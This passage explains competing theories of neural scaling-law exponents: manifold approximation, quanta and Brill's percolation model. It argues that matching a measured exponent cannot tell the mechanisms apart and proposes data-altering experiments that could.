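An older explanation of power laws, which Brill (2024) calls influential, treats a network as approximating a smooth function rather than learning separate concepts. The inputs may have thousands of components, but they vary in only a limited number of independent ways, d, so they lie on a d-dimensional surface called a *manifold*. For example, photographs of one face contain millions of pixels but may vary mainly in angle, lighting and expression.

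A simple version of the argument shows how d determines the exponent. Suppose the network divides the manifold into N regions and fits a flat piece to the function in each one. The width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). When a flat piece approximates a smooth function, the error is proportional to the square of the region's width, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d). If the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent for size is 4/d. The exponent for data is the same, because the distance between neighbouring training examples is proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −1/d.

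An exponent of 0.1 then corresponds to 40 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.34 to about 12. The prediction that both exponents are equal fits the reanalysis of Chinchilla better than the quantization model's prediction does, but the original analysis of the same models slightly favours the quantization model.

In the manifold theory, a network never acquires anything in one step. Each example slightly improves its answers to similar inputs, so a network that has seen 37 + 45 may be able to estimate 37 + 46. In the quantization model, an example of one concept does not help the network learn the others, just as knowing Anna's birthplace does not help it guess Ben's.

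Brill's own model, in *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, treats these as two regimes of a single theory. It uses percolation, the study of how random links join points into clusters. As in Nayak and Varshney's skill graphs, one large cluster appears above a critical density of links. Near that density, cluster sizes follow a power law.

In Brill's model, a dataset consists either of discrete clusters whose sizes follow a power law or mainly of one low-dimensional manifold. The clusters correspond to quanta, which a network learns one after another. On the manifold, the network fits a smooth function in increasingly fine detail. Both regimes produce power-law learning curves, so the older theories of quanta and manifold fitting could each explain different datasets.

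The model would be most useful for predicting which regime applies to a particular dataset. Natural text seems to contain both arbitrary facts and skills that vary smoothly, so neither regime obviously describes all of it. Brill suggests ways to predict quantitatively how language models scale but leaves the tests to later work.

### Why a matching exponent is not enough

Most of these theories have at least one quantity whose value researchers could choose to match a measured exponent. The table shows the values that would produce the exponent of 0.185 predicted for TinyStories.

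| Mechanism | Data exponent | Values that give 0.185 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting concepts with Zipf weights | α/(1 + α) | α = 0.23 |
| Using a longer context | γ/(2κ) | γ = 0.325, κ = 0.88 |
| Recovering the rules of a hierarchical grammar | ln(V^(s−1)/R)/(2 ln R) | s = 2, R = 8, V ≈ 17 |
| Approximating a smooth function | 4/d | d ≈ 22 |

Only the values for the longer context come from measurements of TinyStories, and even an independently measured value can match by accident. *Predictable Confabulations* estimated a Zipf exponent of 1.23 for scholarly concepts, which gives α = 0.23 and a data exponent of 0.187. This is almost exactly the TinyStories value, although the frequencies of research topics can hardly explain how a network learns to predict simple stories. The slope of the Pythia clusters gives 0.194, also within the margin of error.

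Changing the data is a better way to separate the mechanisms. Suppose researchers shuffle the sentences of a large text, keeping each sentence intact. If the longer-context account is right, the loss should level off early, because context from before the current sentence no longer helps. If networks mainly learn facts stated within single sentences, shuffling should affect the loss much less. Replacing thousands of rare names with a few common ones would have roughly the opposite effect, since it would remove many of the facts to learn but largely preserve the structure of the text. The experiment with the hierarchical grammar is persuasive for classification because it changed one cause in this way and measured the result.

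Several mechanisms may also operate at once, and the measured exponent may then not match the one that any of them predicts. For example, if half of the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.33 and the other half with an exponent of 0.15, the total falls with an average exponent of about 0.21 over a thousandfold increase in data. On logarithmic axes, the total stays within 5% of a straight line, so a power law would fit it well, but with an exponent that neither mechanism predicts.
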